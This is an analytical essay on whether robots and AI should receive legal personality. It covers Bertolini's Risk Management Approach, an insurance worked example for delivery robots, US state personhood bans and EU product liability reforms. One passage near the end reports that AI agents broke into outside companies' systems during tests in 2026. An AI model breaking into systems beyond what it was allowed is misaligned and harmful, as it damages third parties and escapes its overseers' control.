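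The point about creditors is the strongest objection to limited liability for robots that move among the public. A child knocked over by a delivery robot never agreed to deal with it and could not have asked for more security. Professional investors who trade with a registered program can check its capital first, so trading software is a better candidate for limited liability. Even so, a market crash caused by the program could hurt savers who had never heard of it.

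Avila Negri and Bertolini agree that the uses of robots differ too much for a single model. Avila Negri concludes that each use needs its own liability rules, and that a single kind of legal person for all of them would hide their differences. Bertolini could reply that a legislature can design a separate kind of person for each class of use, with its own capital requirements. But tailoring each status more closely to its class gives up more of the familiarity and simplicity that make company law attractive.

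### Positions since 2022

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, took up the question in July 2025 in a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. As Whittaker notes in *Should AI be given legal personality?*, the paper does not propose any reforms. The practical concern behind it is that victims might struggle to obtain compensation when they cannot trace an AI system's decision to a developer or user, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025).

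Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the Commission as calling personality a "perhaps radical" option that lawmakers are likely to consider more often as AI advances. The Commission notes that different kinds of legal person can have different rights and duties, and it distinguishes AI systems that have owners or controllers behind them from those that are entirely separate. This is close to Bertolini and Episcopo's idea of a narrow status. But the Commission also doubts that any current system is "sufficiently advanced to warrant" personality, so its test is how sophisticated the system is. Bertolini and Episcopo would ask what legal problem the status solves, and a more advanced machine does not necessarily create a problem that personality would solve.

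American scholars have continued to make practical arguments. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) surveys proposals to make AI systems directly liable for harm, or to let them serve as trustees and company directors, roles usually reserved for legal persons. Liebman also records the fear that the people behind such a system would use its personality to avoid liability. Salib and Goldstein's safety argument for AI rights is also a practical one. No court or country had clearly recognised a machine as a legal person when Liebman wrote. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never published documents to confirm this.

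Two US states have ruled the option out. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a longer list that also includes AI. Robots were only a small part of the debate. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, and complained that activists were using personhood to keep natural resources out of use. Her first draft excluded all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have covered human beings and companies. In North Dakota, a 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI and corporations, but legislators turned it into a general definition of "person" before passing it.

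Legislators' reasons for these laws were largely ontological. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, based on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, reports that they used a genetic test for personhood, which they had first adopted to recognise embryos as persons. The sponsor of the Utah law said that it identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it". Yet both states still treat companies as persons, although companies have no genes. Legislators relied on a view of what machines are to exclude a status that, on Bertolini and Episcopo's account, would imply nothing about a machine's nature.

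The bans may also fail to prevent what critics of electronic personhood have most reason to fear, a company that software runs and nobody owns. Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personality of "autonomous corporations", which AI operates. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company, so a law that denies personhood to AI does not clearly prevent such a company. Idaho's ban does exclude a registered electronic person with compulsory capital and named backers.

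## Whether liability rules and insurance make personality unnecessary

A registered electronic person with compulsory capital would give accident victims a source of compensation, but so would an insurance policy. Bertolini and Episcopo accepted this in 2022 and wrote that, for accidents, legal personality would mainly serve to cap liability. A robot starts with no money, so a person or company has to provide its capital, and this may well be the same party that would have to pay under existing product liability rules. If the robot instead earned fees, for example for each parcel it delivered, and paid victims out of those, its customers would be funding the compensation and the fee would work like a tax on them. A legislature could get the same result as provided capital with insurance or a simple limit on damages, and the same result as fees with a no-fault scheme, which collects money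 from users and pays victims regardless of who was to blame.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 delivery robots, 1% of the robots cause an accident each year, and each accident does €50,000 of damage. The ten accidents cause a yearly loss of €500,000, or €500 per robot, and the law can only decide who bears it.

| Arrangement | Who funds the compensation | Victims receive | Victims bear themselves |
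|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly liable operator with insurance | Operators, through premiums of €500 per robot | €500,000 | Nothing |
| No-fault fund | Operators or customers, through a levy of €500 per robot | €500,000 | Nothing |
| Electronic person with €20,000 and no insurance | Whoever provided the robot's capital | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Statutory cap of €20,000 per accident | Operators, at an average of €200 per robot | €200,000 | €300,000 |

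In practice, premiums and levies would be somewhat higher, to cover administration and the insurer's profit. Operators would pass on what they could through delivery charges, so customers would probably pay much of the cost in the first two cases.

Both the electronic person and the cap leave each victim €30,000 short. The electronic person is also more cumbersome, because the robots' backers have to set aside €20 million across the fleet, of which only €200,000 goes to victims in a year. A robot that has paid out its €20,000 has nothing left for its next victim unless someone adds money. The legislature could require each electronic person to carry €50,000 of insurance, and victims would then receive full compensation. But that compensation would come from the insurance, which the operator could have bought without making the robot a person.

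Legal personality and a cap on the operator's liability differ if the operator goes bankrupt. A robot with legal personality would hold its €20,000 separately, out of reach of the operator's other creditors, whereas a victim with a capped claim against the operator would have to compete with them. Compulsory insurance largely removes this difference, since the insurer pays the victim.

The example also assumes that accidents happen independently. If a faulty software update made every robot cause an accident in the same year, the damage would be €50 million, a hundred times what the insurer or the fund had collected. The insurer or the fund would need large reserves or someone to share the risk. A fund that covered only a small class of robots would also be unstable, because with 20 robots a single accident would cost €2,500 per robot. This is one reason Bertolini and Episcopo make the choice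 between these tools depend on the size of the market.

### The Risk Management Approach

For most accidents, Bertolini prefers his own Risk Management Approach. It places liability on the party best able to minimise a risk and insure against it, whether or not that party did anything wrong. In the example, that party is probably the fleet operator, who chooses the routes, maintains the robots and can insure them all under one policy. A pedestrian can do none of this, and a sensor's maker controls only one component.

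Liability based on fault is supposed to deter careless behaviour as well as compensate victims. Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that it deters well enough, and would leave deterrence to detailed safety regulations that apply before a product reaches the market. Liability rules could then concentrate on getting money to victims as cheaply as possible. In extreme cases, this could mean replacing lawsuits with a no-fault fund. In a second study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, dated July 2025 and with the same title as the first, Bertolini reports that empirical studies have found no clear link between product liability and investment in safety, and that damage to a company's reputation has more effect.

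The victim has one party to sue, which Bertolini called a "single entry point for litigation" in 2020. This matters most when people and machines share a task. If a remote supervisor and a navigation program were both steering the robot that knocked over a child, the family might have to work out which of them failed, and then choose between suing an employer, a software house and a manufacturer under different rules. Under the Risk Management Approach, the family sues the operator, who pays and can then try to recover the money from the others. The businesses may still dispute who caused the accident, but they do so after the family has been paid. Having one identifiable defendant was among the main practical attractions of electronic personhood, and this approach provides one without creating a new legal person.

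Holding the operator liable in any case would also help with small claims. Bertolini observed that the cases litigated under the old Product Liability Directive mostly involved simple products, very serious harm and claimants with the resources of a business. Someone whose bicycle needs a €300 repair after a robot damages it has little reason to pay an expert to examine the robot's software, but might well claim from an operator who has to pay in any case.

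Bertolini argues that liability rules cannot, by definition, raise companies' costs, because a company only pays for damage it causes. This is right about the €500,000 in the example, which the victims would otherwise bear. It is less convincing about a rule with a single defendant, since the operator also pays first for its suppliers' mistakes. If a supplier is insolvent or has excluded its liability by contract, a small operator may never get the money back.

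The two criteria are also in tension with the aim. If paying victims has little effect on how a company behaves, the liable party's ability to minimise the risk should not matter, and its ability to insure would be enough. The first criterion makes more sense if liability deters somewhat. The evidence against deterrence may also reflect how weak the old rules were. By Bertolini's own account, few victims brought claims under the old directive and even fewer won, so producers had little to fear from it. A rule under which operators regularly paid might influence them more.

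The Economic and Social Committee's worry about moral hazard also applies to insurance, because an insured operator may take less care. Insurers can charge accident-prone fleets more, but they need to know the risks. In 2020, Bertolini wrote that there were no data for calculating how often advanced technologies cause harm or how severe the harm is. He was arguing against sorting technologies by risk, but the lack of data also makes insurance harder. If an insurer cannot tell whether 1% or 3% of the robots will cause accidents, it cannot tell whether to charge €500 or €1,500, and it may refuse to insure them.

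### How the verdict changed

Bertolini has assessed electronic personhood three times, and his conclusions differ in scope. In the 2020 study, he found other legal tools preferable for "most of, if not all, existing applications", but saw no grounds for ruling out personality for specific classes of AI systems in the future. His assessment covered every purpose that personality might serve, from compensation to tax.

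The 2022 paper was a little more favourable to personality. Bertolini and Episcopo treated insurance, caps and funds as other ways to achieve the same results, and said the best choice depended on the circumstances. They accepted that in some cases the people behind the machine should simply be liable under the Risk Management Approach, but thought other cases "may well justify" a narrow legal personality.

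In July 2025, Bertolini concluded that existing and reasonably foreseeable technologies do not seem to require legal personality for civil liability, because strict liability and insurance are preferable. In a footnote, he leaves open whether personality might still be useful for other purposes in particular fields, and gives the regulation of capital markets and intellectual property as examples.

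The 2025 verdict on accidents is firmer than the 2020 one, which covered only existing applications, and it also applies to future ones. It has less bearing on other uses of personhood, and is not an argument against registering trading software as an electronic person or letting a system hold a patent on behalf of several firms. It does weaken one of Bertolini's examples from 2020, the expert system that a victim could sue directly, because a strictly liable operator would now be the better defendant. The change of view is his own, since he was mainly responsible for the part of the 2022 paper on functional reasons, and Episcopo is not an author of the 2025 study.

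In 2020 he declined to settle what Parliament had meant by its 2017 proposal, but in 2025 he described the proposal as purely functional and called the radical criticism of it misplaced.

### Whether the alternatives exist in law

The 2025 verdict compares personality with rules that a legislature could adopt, and EU law contains only some of them. Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and compensation funds in 2017, and proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in 2020, but the EU has not adopted a general scheme of either kind for AI. This gap is a problem for victims, but it hardly supports creating electronic persons, because a legislature that did so would need to pass similar rules on insurance or capital, as well as rules on the new status.

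The main reform so far is the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and its maker is liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), makers can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates, as long as they control the software. This partly addresses Parliament's concern in 2017 about robots that become dangerous after leaving the factory.

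The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Investors who lose money through a trading program would therefore have to rely on other rules. This fits Bertolini's decision to treat capital markets separately, although a legislature could also cover these losses by making the program's operator liable.

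Bertolini thinks the revised directive changed procedure and left the underlying rule much as it was. Victims can still claim only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Some of the ten accidents in the example might involve no defect, and medical software that misses a diagnosis may perform badly without being unsafe in this sense. Makers also keep the development-risk defence, under which they escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive excludes damage to the product itself, so the owner of a self-driving car that wrecks itself cannot claim for the car, which is often the largest loss. He adds that phrases such as "excessive difficulty" give judges so much discretion that some may in effect make producers liable for everything. Although this last problem would favour victims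 and the others favour producers, all of them make it hard for companies and victims to predict who will pay.

States have been slow to write the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith surveyed them less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. The German Bundestag adopted its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

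The national laws will also differ. Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering. Someone harmed by an undiscoverable defect could therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany. Bertolini had warned of such differences and would prefer a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) does not let member states make its rules stricter or looser, but it allows liability on other grounds, such as the strict liability of operators for damage from genetically engineered organisms. A state could probably make the operators of delivery robots strictly liable in the same way. Some national rules already help victims more than product liability does. Bertolini mentions an article of the Italian Civil Code that claimants in Italy prefer because it makes responsibility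 easier to prove. If each state adopted its own rule for robots, victims might be better protected, but companies would face the fragmented market that Bertolini wants to avoid.

### The abandoned directive and the strict alternative

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the revised directive. It would have left national fault rules in place and helped claimants through disclosure duties and presumptions about fault and causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal for lack of agreement. Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May, and the Commission withdrew it later that year.

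Bertolini finished his study while the proposal's withdrawal was still pending, and he criticised the text. He argued that claimants would have to prove a lot before they could benefit from the presumptions, and that the proposal would have to fit the fault rules of each state, which differ widely. He expected courts to ignore it in favour of more familiar rules. Of the four options he compared, he ranked keeping the proposal unchanged last, below withdrawing it, because a bad law would also make it harder to pass a better one. He thought rewriting it to include a clear fault-based rule for high-risk AI would be an improvement, but his first choice was strict liability for high-risk systems.

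Under this rule, a single operator, whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use, would pay for the damage. A victim would not have to show a defect or fault, so most of the disclosure duties and presumptions would become unnecessary. The operator could insure against the risk and include the premium in its prices. The rule would put the Risk Management Approach into law, and it would cover all ten accidents in the example if delivery robots counted as high-risk.

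That condition fits poorly with his 2020 view that distinctions based on anticipated risk were "insufficient and unnecessary" and that each class of applications should have separate rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has since defined a high-risk category, which makes such a distinction more practical, but the EU designed the category for safety requirements, not compensation. He also suggests that the law could follow the Act in referring to both a system's provider (the company that supplies it) and its deployer (the one that uses it). Unless the law said which had to pay first, however, victims could again face more than one defendant.

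In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for a new AI liability act (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well. This would fill a gap, since the revised directive requires that a product has been placed on the market or put into service, and a model still in testing probably has not. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU all the rules it needs. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the Act contains no harmonised rules on civil liability. It can prevent accidents and lead to fines,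 but it does not give a company whose systems an agent has damaged a claim for compensation. The Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba wants the Commission to bring back the withdrawn directive, which in its original form is the option Bertolini ranked last.
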